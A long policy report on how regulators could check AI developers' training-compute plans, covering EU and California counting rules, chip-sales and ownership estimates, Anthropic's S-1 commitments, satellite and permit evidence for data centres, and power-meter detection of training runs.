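The European Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities when they work out whether it crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model produces, unless the data is publicly accessible. Discarded examples count too, so a developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. A developer that merges several sets of weights, or starts training from existing weights, must add the compute that went into those weights.

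The list of what a developer may leave out is just as specific:

- experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn from them, including failed attempts to generate synthetic data;
- training a parent model, such as DeepSeek-R1, for use in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- evaluations and red-teaming that do not improve the model;
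- recomputation, in which the chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later.

Under these rules, DeepSeek could leave out of its total its earlier experiments and the training of DeepSeek-R1, the omission that Casper and colleagues criticise. Because the rules exclude recomputation, a developer using the hardware-based method has to subtract the repeated calculations if it measures utilisation from everything its chips do.

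The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. For the plan of 3.1×10^26 FLOP, this allows 2.2 to 4.0×10^26, which covers Epoch AI's whole range of typical utilisation. The margin matters more near the threshold. The developer in the previous section that expected to use 8×10^24 FLOP could use 1.04×10^25, enough to trigger the notification duty, while staying within the margin. The continued monitoring described in that section is meant to catch such cases.

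Outsiders can rarely estimate training compute to within 30 per cent without the developer's figures. Even in its most confident class of estimates, Epoch AI allows for an error of up to a factor of three in either direction. It places GPT-4, whose training it knows only from second-hand reports, in its least certain class, which allows for an error of a factor of 31. To check a plan to within 30 per cent, a regulator would need the developer's inputs as well as its total.

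#### When another company modifies the model

Companies often build on models that others have trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the example, that would be just over 10^26 FLOP. The Commission expects most modifications to stay below that one-third threshold.

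A company that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it must use a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3×10^24, about 30 times lower than the figure the company would use if it knew the original compute. Publishing a model's training compute can therefore spare other companies duties they would otherwise have to assume they had.

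### California's rule and a wider one

Under California's SB 53, the compute total "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law doesn't mention synthetic data, parent models or failed runs. A developer could reasonably leave these out, and the state could reasonably reply that "shall include" doesn't mean "shall include only". The law also doesn't mention a margin of error.

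An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. According to the California State Assembly, it would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3×10^25 operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a run could have crossed the compute threshold without costing enough to be covered. Casper and colleagues recommend covering models that meet either the compute or the cost threshold.

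Their main principle is to count all the compute a developer uses to create a model, not just the "upstream" work that fed into the final version. The total includes parent models, recomputation and versions that the developer trained and then abandoned. They argue that under a narrower rule, developers would move work into whichever activities the rule exempts. They criticize guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, on the same grounds, because it recommends leaving out recomputation and discarded branches of development.

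Casper and colleagues propose two exemptions. The first covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to do less of it. The second covers open models and data that a developer obtains free from others. A company that started from someone else's open weights would therefore leave out compute that the Commission's rule includes. To prevent abuse, they suggest that regulators could still count anything the same developer had released shortly before, for example in the previous six months.

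The wide rule is harder to apply to plans, because a developer can decide in advance how long its final run will last but can't know how many experiments will fail. Research also often serves several models, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguity about which model it counts towards is inevitable. They propose that developers submit an itemised report that auditors can examine, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. Before training, it would be more practical for developers to commit to a figure for the planned training and give a separate, looser budget for experiments.

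### One project with three totals

Suppose the developer's 90-day run is part of a larger project. The figures below for the rest of the project are invented, and all amounts are in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Activity | Compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 | All project compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run | 3.1 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.6 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
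| Private synthetic data, including discarded examples | 0.4 | Counts | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Parent model for distillation | 2.0 | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Failed and exploratory runs | 1.5 | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Recomputation | 0.5 | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counts |
| **Total** | **8.1** | **4.1** | **At least 3.7** | **8.1** |

Counting everything gives a total about twice the one under the European rule. This project is far above every legal threshold, so the choice of rule wouldn't change whether the law covers it. The choice would matter for a project a fiftieth of the size, which would come to 8.2×10^24 FLOP under the European rule, below the threshold of 10^25, but 1.6×10^25 if everything were counted.

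The choice of counting rule also affects what an inspector can conclude. Suppose the developer submits a plan for 4.1×10^26 FLOP, and records later show that its chips performed 6×10^26. The extra compute could have gone entirely to activities that the European rule excludes, or to a second model that the developer never mentioned. To tell these apart, the inspector needs to know which rule the plan followed and how much compute the developer expected to use for the activities the plan left out.

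By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The AGORA text requires it to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether others can verify this.

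## Can chip shipments and capital spending confirm that the hardware exists?

The developer can reach 3.1×10^26 FLOP only if it has 100,000 H100s for 90 days. If those chips exist, one company made them, another probably assembled them into servers, and a third paid for them. All of these companies keep records. Their public records can show whether the world, or a large company, has enough chips for a plan, but are too coarse to show that a particular cluster exists. For that, a regulator would also need the invoices behind them.

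### Who holds the records

TSMC packages many of the AI chips it makes, joining each processor to its memory. The designer, such as Nvidia, sells the finished chips to a cloud company or to a server maker like Dell or Supermicro. Many chips cross a border on the way.

| Record | Who holds the detail | What the public can see | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and packaging | TSMC and the chip designers | TSMC's revenue, and analysts' estimates of each designer's share of output | Quarterly |
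| Chip sales | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Revenue by business line, but seldom unit counts or customers' names | Quarterly |
| Server assembly | Dell, Supermicro and similar firms | Revenue of listed firms, but not individual orders | Quarterly |
| Shipments across borders | Customs authorities | Totals by country and type of product | Monthly |
| Purchases, leases and rental contracts | Buyers and cloud companies | Spending and commitments of listed firms | Quarterly or yearly |

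A regulator with the right powers could demand the private details. Under the Defense Production Act, which BIS used for its 2024 survey, the US government could inspect an American seller's order book, but it would probably need Taiwan's cooperation to inspect TSMC's. Customs authorities already hold a declaration for each shipment, but tariff categories group AI servers with other computers, so the published totals are a poor guide to the number of AI chips.

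### Turning revenue into chip counts

Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI, in its *Methodology* for a database of chip sales, estimates the number this way:

chips sold = (computing revenue × share from that chip model) ÷ average price

Epoch AI first removes the 1 to 4 per cent of revenue that it estimates comes from software and other extras. It then splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For example, they said that the newer Blackwell chips brought in nearly 70 per cent of data-centre computing revenue in the quarter ending April 2025. Epoch AI takes prices from news reports and analysts. These prices are uncertain because large customers negotiate discounts and some reports give the price of a whole server.

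The H100 and its upgrade, the H200, belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hoppers outside China for $100 billion, which works out to $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. The $5,000 difference in price changes the count by about 840,000 chips, more than eight times the number in the developer's cluster.

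Huang's statement also allows a check on the whole method. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, slightly more than he disclosed. He said 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each one, so his figure amounts to 3 million. The model gives 2.54 million, about 15 per cent fewer. A compute plan should define "chip" so that readers know which unit it is counting.

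These are good results for an outsider working from public accounts. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, because Nvidia publishes the most and analysts follow it closely. Across all makers, most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents so that they can be added together, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, with 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. The conversion uses rated speed, but real performance also depends on memory and software.

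### Chips that Google and Amazon design

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and until recently was the only company that bought them, so there were no outside sales from which to count them. But Google buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that completes the design and orders the chips from TSMC. Broadcom reported about $20 billion in AI revenue for its 2025 financial year. It told investors that custom chips made up about 65 per cent of that, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of the custom-chip revenue to Google.

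The price is harder to find. Epoch AI estimates it by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. If Broadcom keeps 60 per cent of the price, a TPU that costs $4,800 to make sells for $12,000, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for the seventh-generation TPU. One research firm put the price at $8,000. The mix of models matters even more, since $12 billion would buy 1 million seventh-generation chips or 2.9 million of the cheaper v6e. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that when it revised its assumptions about the mix and Broadcom's margins in January 2026, its estimate of the TPUs' total computing power rose by 36 per cent, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5 per cent.

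Amazon's Trainium chips have been even harder to count. Epoch AI first estimated that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on Amazon's large data centres and analysts' guesses about what share of the chips those centres held. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The estimate had been about 1.8 times that number, and Epoch AI cut it to match.

Packaging records might have given a better answer. A year before Amazon's disclosure, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for 2025. Adding Epoch AI's later estimate of 300,000 for 2024 gives 1.4 million. One good forecast is weak evidence, but TSMC knows the true numbers and has no obvious reason to help Amazon exaggerate. A regulator with access to TSMC's allocations could check Google's and Amazon's claims without relying on either company.

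TPUs are also becoming easier to trace because Google now supplies them to outside customers. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Such deals leave contracts with both the supplier and the customer.

### Who owns the chips

Nvidia reports the combined share of its revenue that comes from its largest customers. In the quarter ending January 2026, the top five cloud and technology companies accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides such totals among companies in the *Methodology* for a second database, which covers chip ownership. For most of 2025, it attributes 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, about 13 per cent to Meta, about 9 per cent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 per cent to Oracle. It then adds 3 to 6 per cent to these companies'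 chip counts because large buyers pay less per chip.

Several of these shares are educated guesses. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11 per cent in 2024. If it had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024. Epoch AI thought this unlikely because Meta was expanding its AI spending so quickly, and it raised its estimate of the share. The reasoning is sensible, but no purchase record supports the higher estimate.

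Counting all makers' chips, Epoch AI estimates that these five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It found that Google owned the most because of its TPUs. Such totals can also contain simple mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its ownership data because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

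AI developers often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, which the database credits to the cloud companies. An Epoch AI researcher's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of chip use by five leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A regulator checking a plan from a developer that rents its chips will usually need to start with the cloud company's accounts.

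### What company accounts add

Listed companies publish several figures relevant to a compute plan. Capital expenditure is what a company has spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Purchase commitments are contracts to buy things it has not yet received, and lease obligations are rent it has agreed to pay. Cloud companies also report contracted future revenue, which is revenue from services they have sold but not yet delivered. A developer's commitment to rent chips should match part of a cloud company's contracted revenue, but the cloud company usually publishes only one total for all its customers.

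Capital expenditure is the easiest of these to find but the least specific. In 2025 Microsoft spent about $110 billion, Google about $90 billion and Meta $72 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia hardware accounted for only around 30 per cent of Microsoft's and Meta's capital spending in 2024. Amazon spent more than any of the three, but a large minority of that went on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. None of the four reports how much it spent on AI chips.

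A company's accounts are much more useful when it does little besides renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, one such company, disclosed that it had 250,000 chips at the end of 2024 and reported its power capacity throughout 2025. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate how many chips CoreWeave added during 2025. It then assumed that customers paid $2 an hour for a Hopper chip and $3 for a Blackwell, and that CoreWeave rented out 80 per cent of its capacity. This implied revenue of $4.93 billion, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. As with DeepSeek's figures, though, the hardware figures and the reported revenue both came from the company itself.

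#### Anthropic's filing

Private companies publish little of this until they want to sell shares to the public. American companies must then file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, published its S-1 on 26 October, and filed its third amendment, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 17 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) called the published S-1 the clearest view yet of how frontier developers pay for their models.

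The first public version of Anthropic's S-1 left the table of contractual obligations blank. The table had also been blank in the confidential draft and five confidential amendments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Anthropic supplied the total on 2 November and updated it on 10 November to $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 (both figures are from Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). About half the total, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

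The filing also describes many of the individual deals. These are the largest with a single named supplier, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) listed them from the October version:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPUs) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases; some capacity in 2026, more from 2027 | Only after a default |
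| SpaceXAI (Nvidia chips) | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, at 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Google (TPUs) | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon (Trainium and other chips) | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft (Nvidia chips) | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

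A commitment is better evidence of future hardware when the customer can't easily cancel it. In *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), the investment firm AdValorem counted about $213.8 billion of the 2 November total, just under a quarter, as open to termination or dependent on conditions that suppliers or Anthropic had yet to meet. The total leaves out another $150 to $175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under deals without a fixed price.

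Outsiders had estimated the total before Anthropic published it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade and a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion. Tom's Hardware reached much the same upper figure by adding up the named deals, including those without a fixed price. The fixed-price deals alone come to about $637 billion, roughly $258 billion less than the $895.4 billion Anthropic disclosed on 2 November. Lease interest and later changes may explain part of the gap, but the October filing also mentioned deals it did not describe. A regulator that relied on the named fixed-price contracts could have missed more than a quarter of the total.

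Even the completed filing lacks much of the detail of a compute plan. Anthropic did not state its capacity in gigawatts, divide it by chip type, or explain how it allocates its compute, which it treats as one shared resource. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. With that spending, Anthropic could plausibly support a very large training run, but the $5.93 billion also covers experiments and staff use of its model, Claude.

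OpenAI has filed confidentially and put off its listing until next year, so it has no comparable public statement of its commitments. Outsiders have to look for its contracts in its suppliers' filings, as they did for Anthropic's before October. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that SpaceX's filing revealed a contract for Anthropic to rent xAI's chips, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, traces Anthropic's reported $6.8 billion deal with CoreWeave to a CoreWeave press release but found it in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings. Suppliers' filings can confirm that a contract exists, but a contract's absence from them is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

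### Chips that are late, resold or smuggled

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which is often a server assembler. The chips may not be running in a data centre until weeks or months later. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and, assuming a delay of one quarter, that 16 million were in operation. The difference of about 4 million would fill 40 clusters the size of the developer's. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory at the time, which Epoch AI leaves out of its ownership figures.

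Other chips go to a different user from the one in the seller's records. Resellers have diverted Nvidia chips to China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3 per cent of all chips sold but roughly a third of China's computing power. *AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, reported an earlier estimate of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone.

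These wide ranges show that the record of a chip's first sale is weak evidence of where the chip is now. Diversion is also very uneven. Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from sales that Nvidia attributed to the largest cloud companies, CoreWeave or xAI, and thinks that most passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. If that is right, smuggling is little reason to doubt a plan to use Microsoft's chips, but a much stronger reason to doubt one that relies on an obscure reseller. Smuggling also means that a developer could train a model that no one would expect from its government's sales records.

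### Checking the plan for 100,000 chips

At Huang's average of $25,000 per chip, the developer's 100,000 H100s would cost $2.5 billion. Using Epoch AI's range for Hopper prices in 2025, the total would be $2.2 to $3.0 billion, and at the price in public listings for complete H100 servers, about $35,000 per chip, it would be $3.5 billion. Epoch AI rates each Blackwell at roughly two and a half H100s, so the developer could instead buy about 40,000 Blackwells at $33,000 to $42,000 each, for a total of $1.3 to $1.7 billion.

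A purchase of $2.5 billion would be about 3 per cent of Meta's capital spending in 2025, too little for an outsider to pick out. In computing power, 100,000 H100s would be 3.4 per cent of Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.2 per cent of all makers' shipments. If Epoch AI's usual margin of error applied to Nvidia's figure, Nvidia could have shipped anywhere from about 2.0 to 4.4 million H100 equivalents, a range about 25 times the size of the cluster. Shipment estimates would still expose an absurd claim, such as a start-up saying it had bought 5 million H100s that quarter, which is more computing power than the whole industry shipped.

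If the developer rents the chips at $2 an hour each, 90 days would cost $432 million, about twice the cost at Heim and Koessler's optimistic rate from 2024. The $432 million is 0.6 per cent of what a company with Anthropic's commitments owes in the coming year. The cluster would be easier to spot in the accounts of a company like CoreWeave, because it would use about a fifth of the 497,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates CoreWeave was running at the end of 2025.

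Company records could confirm much that the public estimates can't. The regulator could ask the developer for its invoice or rental contract and ask the seller or cloud company for its copy. The two copies should agree on the number and model of chips and the delivery date, so the developer would need the other company's help to make a false claim undetected. This safeguard is weaker if the cloud company owns a stake in the developer, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic.

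The regulator may also have to check records from several years ago. Nvidia sold most of its H100s in 2023 and 2024, so a run planned for next spring could use chips that don't appear in recent shipment figures. An invoice from 2023 would prove that the developer bought the chips, but the regulator would need evidence from the site to know that they were still running there.

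## Can electricity use and satellite images confirm it?

Chips draw power and give it off as heat when they run, so the developer's 100,000 H100s need a large enough electricity supply and cooling system. Outsiders can see or measure both and use either to estimate how many chips a site could run, but it is much harder to estimate how much training the chips did.

### From megawatts to chips

*xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, September 2025) puts the first Colossus data centre, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 300 megawatts (MW). It held roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s, which works out to 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that ratio, the developer's 100,000 chips would need about 150 MW. The ratio is probably a little high, because Colossus also held about 30,000 newer chips, and including them gives 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

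A figure in megawatts also depends on which equipment it covers. Epoch AI starts with the power of the servers and adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which gives what the industry calls IT power. It then multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, to include cooling and losses in the power supply. Sastry and colleagues' figure for H100 servers, 1.25 kilowatts per chip, gives these totals:

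| Measure | What it covers | Power for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Server power | The chips and the rest of their servers | 125 MW |
| IT power | All computing equipment | 143 MW |
| Facility power | The whole site, including cooling | 171 to 200 MW |

The 150 MW estimate is therefore close to the IT power. If the site's whole grid connection were 150 MW, the site could run only about 75,000 to 88,000 chips.

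The calculation also works in reverse, from the site to the training run. Suppose a regulator has confirmed 150 MW of IT power and 100,000 H100s. If the chips train for 60 days at 30 per cent utilisation, they perform 1.5×10^26 FLOP. If they train for 120 days at 50 per cent, the total is 5.1×10^26. The largest plausible run is more than three times the smallest, even though the number of chips is certain. If the regulator knows only the megawatts, the range widens, because newer chips do more work per watt. At the ratio Epoch AI estimates for a site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 150 MW could support the equivalent of 174,000 H100s, which would raise the upper figure to about 8.9×10^26. The developer might also use the site only for inference.

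Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that measuring a site's electricity use does surprisingly little to narrow down how much computation it did if the operator is trying to deceive the verifier. Every operation takes energy, but the amount depends on the numbers the chip multiplies, the format it stores them in and the chip's voltage, and a meter on the power cable cannot detect any of these.

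Kimpson and colleagues measured A100 chips and calculated how much undeclared computation a power reading could not rule out, as a share of the machine's maximum in the declared number format. The worst case was 116 per cent, which exceeds 100 because hidden work could use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 per cent. The developer's cluster could perform 7.7×10^26 FLOP in 90 days at peak speed. If the A100 result held for H100s, 41 per cent of that would be about 3.2×10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the entire planned run. Further restrictions and checks, including rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, reduced the uncertainty to 5.9 per cent, but they require much more access than reading a meter.

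### What satellite images show

Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centres, which it finds through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images. It recognises them by their rows of backup generators, a nearby electrical substation and, above all, the cooling equipment on the roof or around the building. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it has worked out how cooling capacity varies with the type of unit and the number and size of its fans. An analyst can then count the units in an image and calculate:

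IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead comes from the heat that the cooling equipment also removes from power supplies and lighting. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

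Few estimates are that close. Epoch AI thinks that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the developer's 150 MW site, this means an analyst could report anything from 107 to 210 MW, or roughly 71,000 to 140,000 H100s. When Epoch AI could compare its model's results with other figures, the results were between 77 and 118 per cent of those figures. However, it had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so the comparison probably makes the model look more accurate than it is.

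Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its estimate came to 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 78 per cent. A site's absence from the database is therefore no evidence that the site doesn't exist.

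Estimates are more trustworthy when several kinds of evidence agree. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, based on evidence including direct reports, cooling equipment and chip counts. It settled on 147 MW.

Images rarely show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) names Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take all of the computing capacity at the first Colossus site. The change of user was not visible in the image from 15 June, which showed no major changes since February apart from some solar panels, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*.

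### Colossus 2: a gigawatt announced early

xAI's second Memphis site allows a comparison between a company's announcements and outside observations. The company bought the warehouse in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. By 8 September, satellite images showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW (Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives the dates and estimates).

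In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 GW in April, Teslarati reported. Epoch AI's researchers looked at satellite images and found cooling for only about 350 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

SpaceX acquired xAI that February and then had to describe its data centres to investors. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement from about four months after Musk's announcement, reports that Colossus and Colossus 2 together have "approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". It also defines "gigawatt-scale" infrastructure by what it is designed to handle, so a site could qualify before it had enough chips to use a gigawatt.

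| Date | Company's figure for Colossus 2 | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 110,000 chips and 210 MW, from the later filing | 239 MW |
| January 2026 | 1 GW, with 1.5 GW promised for April | 239 MW, with more cooling under construction |
| April 2026 | A second cluster of 110,000 chips and 220 MW, from the later filing | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | At least 220,000 more chips and over 400 MW, which the filing called the next phase | 946 MW |
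| February 2027 | | 1,531 MW (projected) |

Epoch AI's estimates rely partly on the company's own filing. The filing's figures of 210, 430 and 830 MW appear to refer to server power, and adding Epoch AI's usual 14 per cent gives its estimates of 239, 490 and 946 MW. The satellite images show when each expansion was finished and whether it had enough cooling. For June, the visible cooling could support only about 850 MW of IT power, a tenth less than the 946 MW estimate. A regulator that wanted to check the company's figures independently would have to use the lower number.

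The January estimate of 350 MW, made without the filing, was well above the 239 MW that Epoch AI now gives for that month. A gap like this would be expected if xAI installed cooling before the chips arrived. Visible cooling sets an approximate upper limit on the chips in use, which was enough to refute a claim of 1 GW but could not have been used to detect an exaggeration from 239 to 300 MW.

Outsiders' forecasts were wrong as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that the site's total power would pass 1 GW in February 2026, but it seems to have done so between April and June. If a developer had planned to start a large training run there in February, satellite images from January would have given a regulator good reason to doubt the date.

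### Permits, grid requests and energy reports

Data centres normally need air-quality permits for their backup diesel generators, and the permit application often gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Developers usually apply before installing the equipment, so permits can reveal a site's planned size earlier than images can. Companies often install enough generator capacity to power the whole site at peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI data centres increasingly install less capacity than that, and a permit shows only what the developer intends to install.

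xAI's Colossus 2 data center shows how far permits can differ from what a company builds. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found a permit for 41 generators that xAI had yet to install, while satellite images showed about 59 turbines already there. A regulator relying on permits alone would have counted the 41 generators and missed the turbines. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency found xAI had run turbines in violation of federal law.

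Cleanview found that Colossus 2 was taking no utility power, so the local utility's records could not have confirmed the site's power supply either. The utility was still studying connections of 260 MW to 1.1 GW. To check a site like this, the regulator would need records from the turbine supplier or the gas company.

A developer that wants grid power has to request a connection, often years before the site opens. These requests greatly overstate what companies will build, because a company can apply in several places and build in only one. In 2026 the queue of requests to connect to the Texas grid reached about 474 GW, more than five times the grid's peak demand of about 85 GW in August 2023. If all of it were for AI data centres, construction and equipment would cost about $14 trillion at Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt. Texas paused approvals for data centres in August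 2026. A request for 150 MW is therefore weak evidence that a cluster will be built, but the lack of any request would be evidence against a plan that needs a new grid connection.

Reports of actual electricity use are more reliable but arrive late. Since 2024, EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use and installed capacity every year. The developer's site would have 300 times that much IT power. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due in May, so a run from March to June 2027 would first appear in a report in May 2028. The public sees only national and EU totals. An official with the site's own report would see only one figure for the year, and 90 days of training at 150 MW would add the same 324 gigawatt-hours to it as 90 days of inference at that power.

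In the United States, the federal survey of utilities records electricity sales by class of customer, such as commercial or industrial. These classes are too broad to identify a data centre, so a regulator would have to ask the utility for the site's meter readings.

### Can a power meter recognise training?

Hourly meter readings are more informative than a yearly total because training and inference draw power in different patterns. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering literature, describes training as a steady load, with thousands of chips running near their rated power for days or months. Inference rises and falls daily and weekly with the number of people using the model. A study cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that training clusters left only about 3 per cent of their power capacity unused at peak, compared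 with about 21 per cent for inference. A steady hourly record could therefore suggest a long training run, but only weakly, because a company can also keep its chips busy all night with inference that nobody is waiting for, such as bulk evaluations.

Faster power measurements make training easier to distinguish from other work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 and told training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models the classifier had not seen. But the sensor has to be right next to the chip, and a regulator is unlikely to get 100,000 of them installed.

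A meter at the edge of the site would be a more practical way to distinguish training from inference. In each training step, the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power. This cycle repeats about once a second, and because the chips are synchronized, the whole site's power draw should rise and fall with it. Inference requests start and finish at different times, so they don't produce this pattern.

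*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this pulse. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency, and looks for one frequency that stands out across the pieces. The detector allows for drift in that frequency, since an overheated chip or a congested network can slow the whole run. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide. The detection rate of a simpler test, which looked for a fixed frequency, fell from 98 to 59 per cent when the frequency drifted slightly.

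The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. The detector's false-alarm rate was 1 per cent per five-minute window, which would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest developer's site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results from many windows and kept the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent per day. With the most effective disguise they tested, 13 per cent of runs still went undetected after a day. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model, which would lengthen the developer's 90-day run to almost six months.

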